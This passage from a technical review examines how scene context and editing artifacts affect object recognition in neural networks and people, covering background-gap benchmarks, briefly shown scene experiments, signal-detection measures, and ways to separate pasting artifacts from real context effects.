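| SigLIP encoder | Kuhn and colleagues | 89.4% | 78.4% | 11.1 | 2.0 |
| LeVLJEPA encoder | Kuhn and colleagues | 91.0% | 79.8% | 11.3 | 2.3 |

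The best of these networks now name about 90% of objects correctly on random backgrounds, compared with 78% in 2020. The gap in percentage points between Mixed-Same and random backgrounds has to shrink as a network nears 100% on Mixed-Same, but the ratio of errors has not improved in the same way. A random background still roughly doubles the errors of the large DINOv2, as it did for AlexNet. The newer networks make fewer mistakes of every kind, but unsuitable backgrounds still cause a large share of the mistakes that remain.

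The encoders Kuhn and colleagues tested have background gaps about twice as large as DINOv2's. Part of this dependence on backgrounds may come from the last step of training, in which classifiers on top of the encoders learned nine broad classes from ordinary photographs, much as the 2020 networks with the largest gaps did. Kuhn and colleagues describe their own encoder, LeVLJEPA, as less sensitive to backgrounds than the other two because it lost the least accuracy between the original images and Mixed-Rand. But its background gap, which accounts for the effects of editing, is level with SigLIP's.

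Other recent tests use new composites. Piekarek and Szyc (2025), in *ImageNet-BG*, put ImageNet objects on photographs of real scenes and textures. ConvNeXt-L was the most robust network they tested, but its accuracy still fell by up to 6.4% on real backgrounds. *Corner Cases* varies the size and position of objects in its composites and reports that both can affect how much a network relies on the background.

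Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, used a graded scale instead of the usual division into matching and mismatched backgrounds. They removed the objects from 1,137 ImageNet photographs, filled the holes, and pasted in other objects, ranging from close relatives of the original to very different ones. They measured how different two classes are by comparing the weights that trained classifiers use to recognise them, averaged over ten networks.

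Accuracy fell steadily with this distance in all 35 networks that Bersch and colleagues tested, by 9 to 19 points from the nearest classes to the farthest. CLIP followed the same trend, so learning from text as well as pictures had not removed the effect. On some backgrounds, however, accuracy rose with distance. Most of these showed human environments such as rooms, while natural scenes were the most likely to interfere with recognizing unrelated objects. They suggest that natural scenes look more alike and so create stronger expectations.

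Their scale measures co-occurrence only indirectly. Two kinds of bird can have similar weights because they look alike, perch in similar trees, or both. When Bersch and colleagues instead measured distance with a dictionary-like hierarchy of word meanings, the curve had a different shape. The steady decline therefore applies to differences as image classifiers represent them, and it may not hold for every reasonable measure of how out of place an object is.

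They also tested whether one vision transformer's errors came from failing to detect the object or from detecting it and still giving the wrong answer. They checked which label each patch supported most in the last layer, using 75,000 composites. In most of the additional errors at larger distances, few patches supported the right label. In a smaller group, many patches supported it but the final answer was wrong. Giving the patches more weight in the final answer raised accuracy by up to 5.7 points on the pictures used to develop the method.

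Both explanations therefore apply to this network, which makes some context errors because it has too little evidence for the object and others because it gives good evidence too little weight. The lack of evidence may also be partly due to context, because by the last layer each patch already includes information from the background around it.

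## Experiments on people, and on people and networks with the same images

People also make mistakes about objects that are out of place. Psychologists have studied these mistakes since the 1970s, usually by showing a picture too briefly for observers to move their eyes. The results show whether only neural networks rely on context. They have also led to a long argument about whether a scene changes what people see or only what they guess.

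### Misplaced objects in briefly shown drawings

Biederman and colleagues tested their five relations with line drawings. They drew 42 objects on clear sheets and laid them over 17 backgrounds, such as a kitchen, a farm and a street. Of the 247 resulting scenes, 42 showed the object in a normal place. In the other 205, the object violated one, two or three of the relations.

In each trial, a student read the name of an object, such as "fire hydrant", and then saw a scene for 150 milliseconds. A pattern of random lines replaced the scene, with a dot where one of the objects had been. The student then said whether that object was the one named. The right answer was "yes" in half the trials.

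The 96 students missed 24.9% of the objects in normal places and 45.0% of those that violated a relation. Violations raised the miss rate for large objects as well as small ones, and even for objects the students were looking straight at.

A miss doesn't prove that an object was hard to see, because a student who says "no" more readily will also miss more objects. Psychologists therefore calculate a measure of sensitivity, d′, from the hit rate (how often people say "yes" when the object is there) and the false-alarm rate (how often they say "yes" when it isn't):

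d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A hit rate of 75% with a false-alarm rate of 16% gives a d′ of about 1.7, and so does a hit rate of 55% with a false-alarm rate of 6%. A student could therefore move from the first pair to the second just by becoming more cautious.

In the experiment, false alarms rose slightly when objects violated a relation, so general caution doesn't explain the misses. Sensitivity (d′) fell from 1.62 with no violation to 1.14 with one, 0.78 with two and 0.54 with three.

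Biederman and colleagues then corrected for the objects' size, camouflage and distance from the centre of the picture. The corrected d′ was 1.70 for normal objects, 1.42 for objects in an unlikely scene, 1.24 for floating objects, 1.05 for objects in an unlikely position and 0.61 for objects of the wrong size. Letting the background show through an object did not lower d′ (1.77).

These results counted against a popular theory of the time, in which vision first works out surfaces and supports, then identifies each object, and only then relates the objects to one another. If that were right, people would notice an object's wrong size or position only after identifying it, so the error could not interfere with identification.

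A violation affected detection of only the object involved. When a sofa floated in a street, students detected a normal hydrant on the pavement as well as usual. They had evidently understood that the scene was a street, and this understanding either made the sofa harder to detect or failed to make it easier.

In a second experiment, 48 students knew in advance which object to look at and where it would be, and judged whether anything was wrong with its place in the scene. They noticed 88% of the violations after 150 milliseconds and wrongly reported violations for 10.3% of the normal objects.

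### Seeing or guessing

Hollingworth and Henderson (1998), in *Does consistent scene context facilitate object perception?*, repeated the first experiment and also found that people detected objects better when they fit the scene. But the advantage disappeared when they controlled for people's readiness to say "yes", and when people had to choose between alternatives. These results suggest that the students in the 1982 experiment had been guessing from the scene.

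This objection may apply to Biederman and colleagues' results because of how they counted false alarms. Measuring how well people see a hydrant in a kitchen requires knowing how often they say "yes" to "fire hydrant" when the kitchen has none. In the 1982 experiment, they sorted false alarms by whether the object at the dot was misplaced, not by whether the named object suited the scene. The named object suited the scene in 70% of the trials where the right answer was "no", and the students gave fewer false alarms when it didn't.

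Suppose a student sees hydrants equally well in streets and kitchens but is more cautious about reporting them in kitchens. Hits and false alarms are 75% and 16% in streets, and 55% and 6% in kitchens, so the true d′ is about 1.7 in both. If an experimenter pools the trials in which the named object is absent, and 70% of those trials use names that suit the scene, the false-alarm rate is 13% for both settings. The calculated d′ is then 1.80 in streets and 1.25 in kitchens. With these invented rates, caution alone lowers d′ by more than Biederman and colleagues found for objects in unlikely scenes.

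The objection is weaker for objects of the wrong size. A giant hydrant still belongs on a street, so a student who guessed from the type of scene would say "yes". Yet size violations gave the lowest d′ of all.

A choice between two names that suit the scene equally well removes the bias, but it also removes most of the benefit of a correct prior. Knowing that the scene is a street helps to distinguish a hydrant from a frying pan, but not from a mailbox. The simplified Bayesian rule therefore predicts what Hollingworth and Henderson found.

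Statistics like d′ can't show whether perception changes. In *Signal detection measures cannot distinguish perceptual biases from response biases*, Witt, Taylor and colleagues dispute the common assumption that if bias changes and d′ doesn't, only the answer has changed. Hits and false alarms for "frying pan" would both rise if a kitchen made every vague shape look more like a kitchen object, but also if people became more willing to say "yes".

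### Naming objects in photographs

Later researchers mostly asked people to type the object's name. This makes a blind guess unlikely to succeed, since a kitchen can contain dozens of things. In an influential experiment of this kind, Davenport and Potter (2004) used colour photographs with an object pasted into the foreground, such as a priest in a church or on a football field. According to the summary in *The Effect of Consistency on Short-Term Memory for Scenes* (Gong, Xuan and colleagues, 2017), people who saw a picture for 80 milliseconds named both the object and the background more accurately when the two matched.

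Munneke, Brentari and Peelen (2013), in *The influence of scene context on object recognition*, repeated the object-naming test with the original pictures and 12 participants, who answered in Italian. Five raters marked the answers without seeing the backgrounds, and a vague answer such as "person" for the priest counted as wrong. Participants named 77.4% of the objects correctly on matching backgrounds and 56.0% on mismatched ones.

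Some of the objects also looked like their matching scenes; the priest's robes, for example, had the same colours as the church wall. Munneke and colleagues therefore made greyscale pictures with pairs of similarly shaped objects, such as a street light and a living-room lamp, and showed each object in both settings. Accuracy was 63.0% in the right setting and 49.7% in the wrong one. A marker that usually showed people where the object would appear did not remove the difference.

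According to Lauer, Schmidt and Võ (2021), in *The role of contextual materials in object recognition*, response bias cannot explain these naming results. That is true of blind guessing, but informed guessing could produce much of the effect without changing how the object looks. Someone who glimpses a lamp in a street may well type "street light", since that is the most likely lamp to find there. The answer is correct for a street light and wrong for a living-room lamp.

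Melissa Võ's research group in Frankfurt has studied which features of a scene affect object recognition. Lauer, Cornelissen and colleagues (2018), in *The role of scene summary statistics in object recognition*, showed small pictures of objects on scenes, on textures computed from those scenes, and on scrambled versions that kept only the colours. The textures preserved local patterns such as edges but not the layout. On real scenes, people named objects that fit the scene more accurately than objects that didn't, but there was no reliable difference on textures or colours.

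The 2021 study used close-ups of materials, such as bathroom tiles, behind objects that fitted (a perfume bottle) or didn't (a pinecone). The difference in naming between the two kinds of object narrowly missed statistical significance. Other objects and their arrangement also affect recognition. *Spatial context in recognition* (Bar and Ullman, 1996) found that people recognised objects faster and with fewer errors when the objects were in their proper relative positions.

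The group's experiments differ on whether a matching scene helps recognition. In the 2021 study, a mismatched scene lowered accuracy compared with a scrambled material, but a matching scene did not reliably raise it. An earlier experiment by the group had found that mismatched scenes lowered accuracy and matching scenes raised it. The baseline is part of the problem, because a scrambled picture may itself help or hinder recognition.

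### Brain responses and object states

Both studies also recorded electrical activity at the scalp. An object that didn't fit its scene produced a more negative voltage about 300 milliseconds after the picture appeared (the N300), and again at about 400 (the N400). A word that makes no sense in its sentence also produces an N400, so many researchers link that response to meaning. Some take the N300 as a sign that context acts before people have identified the object, while others doubt that the two responses are distinct.

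Mismatched materials also produced both responses, about as strongly as mismatched scenes did, while mismatched textures produced weaker ones. The brain therefore registers some mismatches that barely affect naming. But a response to a mismatch doesn't show that the object looked different.

Other evidence bears more directly on perception. *Scene consistency enhances state representations of real-world objects* (Markov and Võ, 2025) reviews brain-imaging work in which a degraded picture of an object evoked activity similar to that for the clear object, but only in a suitable scene. Magnetic stimulation of brain areas that process scenes or objects impaired recognition. In another experiment, people's judgments of how noisy a picture was depended on whether the scene made sense.

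Markov and Võ also ran a test in which guessing from the scene should help little. A kitchen or an office may suggest what an object is, but it gives little information about how far a laptop is open or how full a glass is. They used 87 objects, each pictured in up to 20 such states. Participants saw a scene, then the object on top of it for 100 milliseconds, then visual noise. They then turned a virtual wheel to make a picture of the object match the state they had seen. Some scenes suited the object, some didn't, and in a control condition the scene was a blend of one of each.

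In combined data from 116 people, unsuitable scenes raised the average error by about 9% compared with the blended ones. Suitable scenes made no difference. A typical error was 3.4 steps, so the increase was about a third of a step, and the type of scene explained only 0.2% of the variation in errors. An odd scene might also have distracted people or disturbed their memory of the object while they turned the wheel.

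Overall, the evidence indicates that context changes people's decisions and probably their perception, especially when the object is degraded. For clear objects, any change in perception seems small. A change of a third of a step on the wheel is hard to compare with a 21-point drop in naming, but it gives little reason to think that distorted vision causes most of the naming errors.

### How much context people need

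How much context helps depends heavily on the object's size. Zhang, Tseng and Kreiman (2019), in *Putting visual object recognition in context*, measured this in ten experiments with 80 online participants each and 64,000 trials in total. They used 2,259 COCO photographs of objects in 55 categories. For one second, a box marked where the object would be. The picture then appeared, usually for 200 milliseconds, and participants typed one word to name the object. An answer was correct if it matched any name given by a separate group who saw the whole original picture with no time limit.

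The smallest objects were about 1 degree across, roughly the width of a little finger at arm's length, and the largest about 8 degrees. When participants saw only the object in its box, they named 14% of the smallest and 67% of the largest. As the Bayesian rule predicts, adding the rest of the picture helped more with small objects. It multiplied accuracy by 4.7 for the smallest and 1.1 for the largest, to roughly 66% and 74%.

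Other experiments changed the surroundings while leaving the object alone:

| Change to the surroundings | Effect on people |
|---|---|
| Showing more of them | Accuracy rose |
| Mild blur (up to 8 pixels in a picture 1,280 pixels wide) | No measurable harm |
| Heavy blur (32 pixels) | The benefit of context disappeared |
| Cutting the picture into 4 pieces and shuffling them | No measurable harm |
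| Cutting it into 16 or 64 pieces and shuffling them | Accuracy fell |
| Replacing them with a texture that had similar local patterns | Slightly worse than no surroundings |

(The piece containing the object stayed in place when the others moved.) People therefore need only a rough view of the object's surroundings, but that view has to preserve some of the layout. This result and the naming experiments in Frankfurt both suggest that texture alone does little to help people recognize objects, although networks can learn to rely on it.

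For objects 2 and 4 degrees across, blurring the object lowered accuracy more than blurring everything around it by the same amount, even though the object covered far fewer pixels.

People also use context quickly. Seeing the surroundings for 25 milliseconds before the object appeared was enough to improve recognition. Accuracy hardly changed when the whole picture appeared for 50 milliseconds instead of 200. However, a patterned mask shown straight after a 50- or 100-millisecond picture reduced the benefit of context but did not affect recognition of objects shown alone. Zhang and colleagues infer that the brain keeps processing the context after the picture disappears, probably by sending signals back from later stages of vision to earlier ones.

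They gave many of the same pictures to a network they had built, CATNet, which processes the object and the whole picture separately. Context multiplied its accuracy by 2.5 for the smallest objects and by 1.05 for the largest. CATNet also tolerated mild blur, but it was less sensitive than people to the layout. Shuffling had a significant effect on it only with 64 pieces, not with 16.

### Floating, misplaced and oversized objects

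Bomatter, Zhang and colleagues (2021) rendered rooms in a simulated home for *When Pigs Fly* so that they could change one relation at a time, which pasting rarely allows. Their test set had 15,773 pictures and 36 kinds of object. The software drew each object as part of the scene, so there were no pasted edges.

The pictures showed each object in its usual place, or alone against plain grey or random noise. In pictures that violated support, the object was raised 25 centimetres into the air. In pictures that violated co-occurrence, it sat on an unlikely surface, such as a microwave in a bathroom. Some pictures combined the two, with an object floating in front of a wall, window or doorway in a room where it didn't belong. In others, the object was two to four times its normal size.

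About 400 people took part in each experiment. They again saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and named the object in their own words. Normal surroundings improved recognition, especially of small objects, and every violation reduced it. People recognised even enlarged objects less well, although a larger object should be easier to recognise. This fits the very low d′ found in 1982 for objects of the wrong size.

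For small objects, some violations hurt recognition more than removing the surroundings did. People named a small floating object slightly less often than the same object on a plain background, and much less often if it was also in the wrong place. Correct expectations about where objects appear can have this effect. Without a scene, an observer can rely only on how common mugs are overall, but a bathroom wall is evidence against a mug.

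Bomatter and colleagues tested their own two-stream network, CRTNet, on the same pictures. Normal surroundings raised its accuracy by about 4 points. For small objects, it was less accurate with any type of context violation than with no context. They had trained it on real photographs, so the rendered rooms may have been unlike its training images, but this applies to all the conditions.

### Comparing people and networks

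Bomatter and colleagues also published accuracies for people and four networks on the photographs from Zhang and colleagues' study, including versions with the object pasted onto a background from the wrong category. The human figures differ slightly from those in the earlier paper. The table gives the percentage of objects named correctly.

| | Smallest, normal context | Smallest, no context | Smallest, wrong context | Largest, normal context | Largest, no context | Largest, wrong context |
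|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, 200 ms | 56.0 | 10.1 | 5.9 | 88.7 | 77.4 | 59.0 |
| CRTNet | 50.2 | 17.4 | 10.6 | 92.9 | 83.0 | 66.4 |
| CATNet | 37.5 | 6.1 | 3.6 | 81.8 | 74.8 | 47.6 |
| Faster R-CNN | 24.9 | 7.2 | 5.9 | 71.5 | 64.6 | 55.0 |
| DenseNet, crop only | 13.1 | 12.5 | 11.2 | 74.9 | 74.9 | 63.5 |

Normal context helped most with the smallest objects, and there it helped people more than the networks. It added 46 points to people's accuracy on these objects, 33 to CRTNet's and 18 to Faster R-CNN's.

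People were also about as vulnerable to the wrong context as the networks were. For the largest objects, people's error rate was 1.8 times as high with the wrong context as with no context. The ratio was 2.0 for CRTNet, 2.1 for CATNet and 1.3 for Faster R-CNN.

Some of this loss may not be due to context. DenseNet received only a tight crop of the object, yet it scored 11 points lower on the largest objects when the background was wrong. That loss must come from the few background pixels inside the crop or from traces of the pasting. Some of the human loss may have the same cause, since people did worse even when the pasted background suited the object.

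On the rendered rooms, CRTNet's accuracy across 12 conditions correlated with people's at 0.89. Bomatter and colleagues take this as evidence that the network behaves like people. But a version that based its answer only on the object's crop reached the same correlation, so the correlation is poor evidence that people and the network use context in the same way. Much of it may arise because both recognize large objects more accurately than small ones.

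The comparison is unequal in other ways too. People could type any word, while the networks were limited to a fixed list, which had 55 entries for the pasted photographs. People also had decades of experience with real objects. Bomatter and colleagues concede that a completely fair comparison is nearly impossible, and they put more weight on how people's and networks' accuracy changes between conditions than on its absolute level.

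The short viewing time is the most important limit. Two hundred milliseconds prevents people from looking again, although with no mask their brains could go on processing the picture. In ordinary life, people can inspect an object that seems odd. Gong and colleagues review many eye-movement studies in which people looked sooner and longer at objects that didn't belong. (Researchers still dispute whether such objects attract the first glance or only hold the gaze once it arrives.)

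None of these naming experiments measured how well people recognise misplaced objects when they have plenty of time. The people who gave untimed answers in Zhang and colleagues' study saw the objects in their original surroundings. Everyday experience suggests that people rarely fail to name a large, clear object just because it is in the wrong room. Choi and colleagues relied on this ability when they used human labels for their photographs of misplaced objects. A standard classifier gives the same answer however long the picture is available.

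### What human reliance on context justifies

The human results weaken the claim that using context is itself a defect. Someone who ignored the surroundings would fail to name most of the smallest objects in Zhang and colleagues' pictures, and a machine without access to context probably would too.

People's errors in these experiments don't excuse a network that misnames a large, clear object. A person who makes this mistake after seeing an image for a fifth of a second can correct it by looking again, so performance at 200 milliseconds is a low standard for a system that has time to enlarge the object or examine several frames of a video. An error can also be harmful even if people make it too. If a driver and a car's camera both overlook a mattress on a motorway, the car still hits it. And if people and a network both miss a cow on a beach, the network may still have the wrong prior for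 which objects appear on beaches.

People can also notice that an object doesn't belong, as Biederman's students usually did when they knew where to look. This gives them a reason to check their first impression. An ordinary classifier's labels and scores don't indicate whether an object is out of place.

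## Separating editing artifacts from real context effects

Pasting an object into a new scene changes its context, but it also leaves flaws that no camera would produce. A network may fail to recognise a cow pasted onto a beach because it has learned that cows are rarely on beaches or because the cow's outline is jagged, and the drop in accuracy alone isn't enough to tell which.

### How editing can cause errors

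The flaws below could mislead even a network that had learned nothing about which objects belong in which scenes.

| Flaw | How it arises | How it could cause an error |
|---|---|---|
| Hard edge | The cut-out ends abruptly, where a lens would blur the outline slightly | Filters that detect edges respond strongly to the outline and drown out the object's own details |
| Wrong light | The sun or lamp was in a different place in the source photograph | The contrast between object and background is unlike anything in the training photographs |
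| Wrong scale | The object is too large or small for its new surroundings, or the editor shrinks it to fit | Shrinking removes detail, and unusual sizes are harder for some networks |
| Lost shadow | The shadow stays behind in the source photograph | The network may have learned the dark strip under a car as part of a car |
| Mask error | The outline cuts off a leg or includes a strip of the old background | Less of the object remains, or the strip acts as evidence for some label |
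| Mismatched quality | The two photographs differ in sharpness, noise or compression | Fine texture changes abruptly at the border |

Some of these flaws also change the context, because what an object rests on and its size relative to other objects are part of its context. A cow that hovers above the sand and is taller than a beach hut violates both relations. Experimenters testing whether a network associates cows with pastures have to avoid such violations, or at least make them equally common in the pictures they compare.

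Artifacts can also raise accuracy, for example by making the object stand out. In *Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)*, Merlo, Takmaz and colleagues (2025) found that vision-language models did slightly better when a generated object of the same kind replaced the original.

### Pasting the object where it belongs

The basic control is to paste the same object into another scene where it belongs. The drop in accuracy from the original photograph to this composite estimates the effect of editing, and the further drop when the background is incongruent estimates the effect of context. For ImageNet-9, this further drop is the background gap. Some experiments on people take a similar precaution. *Episodic memory and semantic knowledge interact to guide eye movements* used Photoshop to insert the target object into every scene, including those where it was in its expected place.

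The table applies the subtraction to ImageNet-9 and to the cut-and-paste pictures that Zhang and colleagues made from COCO. The figures for people and for the last two networks come from Bomatter and colleagues and cover only the largest objects. All numbers are percentages or percentage points.

| Who or what named the objects | Untouched | Congruent paste | Incongruent paste | Loss put down to editing | Loss put down to context |
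|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet | 96.2 | 82.3 | 76.3 | 13.9 | 6.0 |
| ResNet-50, trained on the nine classes | 96.3 | 89.9 | 75.6 | 6.4 | 14.3 |
| People | 88.7 | 70.7 | 59.0 | 18.0 | 11.7 |
| CRTNet | 92.9 | 87.7 | 66.4 | 5.2 | 21.3 |
| DenseNet, crop only | 74.9 | 67.2 | 63.5 | 7.7 | 3.7 |

The two versions of ResNet-50 each lost about 20 points on the same pictures, but editing accounts for most of the loss in the version trained on ImageNet, while context accounts for most of it in the version trained on nine classes. The same pattern holds across all ten networks in the main comparison by Xiao and colleagues, five of which were trained on ImageNet. Readers therefore have no standard correction for editing that they could apply to someone else's composites.

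The reason for the reversal is unclear. In ImageNet-9, a penguin on a background from a parrot photograph counts as congruent because both are birds. For a network that has learned penguins and parrots as separate categories, that background might be incongruent, and the subtraction would then count an effect of context as an effect of editing. But training on 144 narrower classes instead of nine only slightly reduced the background gap, so this probably explains only a small part of the reversal.

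People's 18-point loss on congruent composites also has several causes. Zhang and colleagues pasted each object into a new picture at the same position it had in the original, so a computer mouse could end up on a wall. They suggest that people did worse because of unnatural borders, wrong relative sizes and the loss of clues specific to the original picture. Only the borders are purely an effect of editing.

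People named 77.4% of the largest objects when they saw them without any surroundings, which helps to divide up the 18-point loss. Removing the original scene lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, and putting the object into a congruent new scene lowered it by another 6.7. The second drop is the better estimate of the harm done by pasting, including wrong sizes and positions. Each of these accuracies has a standard error of about 2 to 3 points, so the split is rough, and it isn't certain that the 18-point loss is really larger than the 11.7 points attributed to context.

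The evidence for a context effect in people is stronger for medium-sized objects. The loss from congruent to incongruent composites was 26 points for objects 2 degrees across and 27 points for objects 4 degrees across.

The crop-only DenseNet's context loss would be close to zero if the subtraction worked perfectly. It was 3.7 points for the largest objects, which could be chance, but 6.9 points for objects 4 degrees across, which probably isn't. CRTNet, which processes the object with its own DenseNet but also receives the whole picture, lost 21.3 and 36.2 points on the same two sizes, so most of its loss must have come from the wider scene.

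### When the subtraction goes wrong

The subtraction is valid only if congruent and incongruent composites have equally bad artifacts, which is often doubtful. If a careless mask leaves a fringe of grass around a cow, the fringe will hardly show in another pasture but will form a bright green outline on a beach. The beach picture then has both a worse edge and a less suitable scene, so the subtraction overstates the effect of context. The fringe could also make the subtraction understate the effect, because a little grass is evidence for "cow".

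Xiao and colleagues reduced this problem by removing bad outlines by hand, and their retraining experiment is also reassuring. The network they trained on random backgrounds had almost no background gap, so random backgrounds don't seem to destroy much more of the information in the objects. However, that network saw many pasted borders in training and may have learned to ignore them, unlike an ordinary network.

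The subtraction also treats the two losses as independent, although the Bayesian rule implies that they aren't. Suppose an object's pixels favour the right label by 100 to 1, a suitable background multiplies these odds by 3, and an unsuitable one divides them by 3. The probability of the right label is then 99.7% on the suitable background and 97.1% on the unsuitable one, a gap of less than 3 points. If pasting damages the object so that its pixels favour the right label by only 10 to 1, the probabilities become 96.8% and 76.9%. The gap grows to 20 points, although the network gives the backgrounds the same weight as before.

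Composites can overstate how much a strange background would matter in an ordinary photograph, even with a perfect congruent control. They can also understate it. If editing made half of the objects unrecognisable against any background, the accuracy gap between congruent and incongruent backgrounds would shrink by half.

### Softening the edges

Another approach is to reduce the artifacts. The most obvious target is the border of the pasted object. Dwibedi, Misra and Hebert (2017) showed in *Cut, Paste and Learn* how easily a detector can learn to rely on it. They wanted to train a detector to find particular products, such as one brand of cereal, without photographing and labelling hundreds of kitchens. They cut the products out of existing photographs, pasted them at random onto pictures of indoor scenes, and trained Faster R-CNN on the results. They tested it on real photographs of kitchens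 that contained 11 of the products.

| Treatment of the pasted edges in training | Mean AP on real photographs |
|---|---|
| None | 65.9 |
| Gaussian blur | 68.9 |
| Poisson blending, which also adjusts the object's colours to the scene | 58.4 |
| A mixture of methods | 72.4 |
| A mixture, with each scene repeated so that only the blending differs | 73.7 |

In the untreated pictures, every product had a sharp border and little else in the scene did. The detector could therefore find products by their borders, which didn't help in a real kitchen. Repeating the same scene with different borders made any single kind of border an unreliable clue, so the detector had to learn more about the products. Adding other pasted objects that it was supposed to ignore raised AP again, to 76.2, presumably because a border no longer guaranteed that a product was there.

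These results come from networks trained on composites. Most networks in context experiments were trained on ordinary photographs, so they had not learned to associate a pasted border with anything. Dwibedi and colleagues show that networks easily detect these borders, which makes the borders a plausible source of error, but they do not show how many errors the borders cause in a test like ImageNet-9.

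Poisson blending gave worse results than no blending, and for one brand of rice AP fell from 57.7 to 20.7. *DeePaste* (2021), which compares several blending methods, notes that Poisson blending often hides large parts of the object. A test that uses it therefore doesn't keep the object's pixels fixed. A simple blur changes only the border, so the wrong light, scale and shadows remain.

### Copying within a picture and rendering

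Rosenfeld and colleagues copied an object to a second place in its own photograph, which keeps the camera, the image quality, most of the lighting and the combination of objects the same. The copy still has a pasted border, may cover something important, and adds a duplicate to the scene. Pasting the object back exactly where it came from avoids the last two problems and isolates the effect of the mask and the border.

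Rendered scenes, such as the simulated rooms used by Bomatter and colleagues, have no pasted borders. But a network trained on photographs may do worse on all rendered scenes, which could distort the gap between conditions for the same reason pasting can.

### Painting the object with a generative model

Image generators can now draw a new object into a photograph with plausible light and shadows. Yang, Jordan and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Common Inpainted Objects In-N-Out of Context* to make COinCO, a set of 97,722 altered COCO photographs. For each photograph, a program chose an object at random, slightly enlarged its bounding box, and used Stable Diffusion to fill the box with an object from a random COCO category.

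Three vision-language models then classified each picture by whether the new object's location, its size and the objects around it made sense. The models agreed on 73,929 pictures, labeling 64,879 as out of context and 9,050 as in context. People who checked 1,000 of these labels agreed with 95% of them.

The set is seriously limited as a test of detectors because Yang and colleagues kept a picture only if the detector YOLOv8x found the new object within three attempts at painting it. In a trial on 1,000 pictures, YOLOv8x found only 68% of the objects that people considered successfully painted. If it missed some of the others because they were out of context, the selection removed errors that a context experiment should count.

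The generator also learned from photographs, so it may be biased towards objects that suit the scene. Yang and colleagues found that the stronger generators Flux and Qwen Image tended to make better-looking objects that suited the scene but were less able to produce ones that didn't. A generator prompted for a toaster in a meadow may draw a poor toaster, and a network's failure to recognise it would then look like a context error.

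Inpainting also leaves traces that are hard to see, so a picture that looks natural to a person isn't necessarily free of artifacts. CAT-Net, a program that detects signs of editing, located the repainted pixels in COinCO with an average precision of 90.3. An ordinary classifier may not respond to these traces.

Yang and colleagues trained small models to judge whether an object fits its scene, and tried to rule out the possibility that the models were relying on editing artifacts. The models' average accuracy on 2,000 unaltered COCO photographs rose from 63.1% to 87.2%, and the researchers take this as evidence that the models had learned about context. But every object in those photographs counted as fitting, so a model that always answered "fits" would have scored 100%. A model that treated editing artifacts as a sign of misplaced objects would also have done well, because the photographs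 had not been edited. A better check would have included unedited photographs of misplaced objects.

### Moving real objects

The most reliable way to avoid editing artifacts is to photograph a real object in the wrong place. Allegretti, D'Innocenzo and Coco (2025), in *The Visual Integration of Semantic and Spatial Information of Objects*, did this for VISIONS, a database of 1,136 scenes. A bathroom, for example, contains either a toothbrush or a flashlight. According to Merlo and colleagues, the database has 165 indoor arrangements, each photographed with a consistent and an inconsistent object on the left and on the right. The light, shadows and sizes are all real. In addition, 185 people rated the objects and scenes, including how well they went together.

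A toothbrush and a flashlight are still different objects, so a network may name the toothbrush more often just because flashlights are harder to recognise. To rule this out, an experimenter needs to photograph both objects in a second scene where the flashlight belongs and the toothbrush doesn't. Another solution is to change only the object's position. *BOiS*, a database made for experiments on visual search, has 130 scenes photographed from a tripod with the same object in a likely place, in a less likely place and absent. This controls for the object but doesn't test what happens when an object doesn't belong in the scene.

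Photographed sets are also small, because someone has to arrange every scene, and mostly limited to objects a person can carry. They are therefore unlikely to include large objects in unusual places, such as an elephant in a living room.

### A protocol for a sound test

A convincing test of context could combine these methods:

1. Paste each object back into its own photograph. If the network's answer changes, the mask or the border is causing errors, so improve the editing before going further.
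2. Paste the same objects into several congruent and several incongruent scenes, at a sensible size and on a suitable surface. Use every background in both roles. If dogs and boats each appear on lawns and at sea, a background that is simply difficult will lower both averages equally.
3. Give the network tight crops of the composites. If it does worse on crops from the incongruent ones, the artifacts are unequal or the background inside the crop matters.
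4. Repeat the test with a different way of blending the edges, and check that the difference between congruent and incongruent scenes remains.
5. Report accuracy on the untouched photographs and on both kinds of composite, so that readers can see how much editing had already weakened recognition.
6. Confirm the result with photographs of objects that someone has physically moved.

No single study described so far does all of this, but some claims are much better supported than others. Xiao and colleagues' finding that classifiers use the type of background as evidence is fairly secure, because all ten networks in their main comparison had a background gap. The size of the effect in unedited photographs is much less certain. Bersch and colleagues' finding that accuracy falls as the object becomes less related to the scene has similar support, because every picture they compared contained a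 pasted object. However, less related objects may also have clashed more with the colours and lighting.

The cut-and-paste results for CRTNet are also still valid, because the crop-only network lost much less accuracy. The claim that people do worse with the wrong scene than with no scene needs some correction. Their accuracy on the largest objects was 18.4 points lower on incongruent backgrounds than with no background, but 6.7 points of that drop also occurred on congruent backgrounds.

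The estimate that a network needs the background for 35% of pictures doesn't measure context alone, because it compares untouched photographs with composites. The finding that, for 87.5% of objects, some background can fool a network doesn't measure context alone either, since a search for the most harmful background will also favour the worst borders and lighting. Both results still describe how networks respond to composites. The elephant in the living room also isn't good evidence of learned context, because the experiment had no matching test with an object that belonged there.

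Unsuitable scenes cause errors even when no object has been pasted in. They did so in the rendered rooms, and Merlo and colleagues report that the congruence effects they found with generated objects also appeared in the VISIONS photographs. The effect may be smaller in unedited photographs, however. Bomatter and colleagues tested CRTNet on UnRel, a set of more than 1,000 real photographs of odd combinations such as a dog riding a bike, and it was only slightly less accurate there than on ordinary photographs.

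## Unaltered photographs and failures in deployed systems

Errors on unaltered photographs can't come from pasted borders or generated pixels. But objects in unusual places often look unusual too. A cow on a beach may be lying down, far from the camera, or dark against bright water. The setting and the cow's appearance then both make it harder to recognize, and a drop in accuracy doesn't show which of them caused it. Staged photographs such as those in VISIONS avoid most of this problem.

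### Familiar and unfamiliar camera traps

*Recognition in Terra Incognita* used pictures from camera traps, which take pictures automatically when they sense heat or movement. No photographer frames the pictures, and the background hardly changes because each camera stays in one place. Beery and colleagues used 57,868 pictures of 15 classes of animal from 20 cameras in the American Southwest. The cameras were all in one region so that the animals and plants would be similar at each location. They trained Inception-v3 on pictures from ten of the cameras, then tested it on pictures that the same cameras took on other days and on pictures from nine other cameras.

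| What the network saw | Error at familiar cameras | Error at new cameras | Difference in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 19.1% | 41.0% | 22.0 | 2.2 |
| Crop of the animal | 8.1% | 19.6% | 11.4 | 2.4 |

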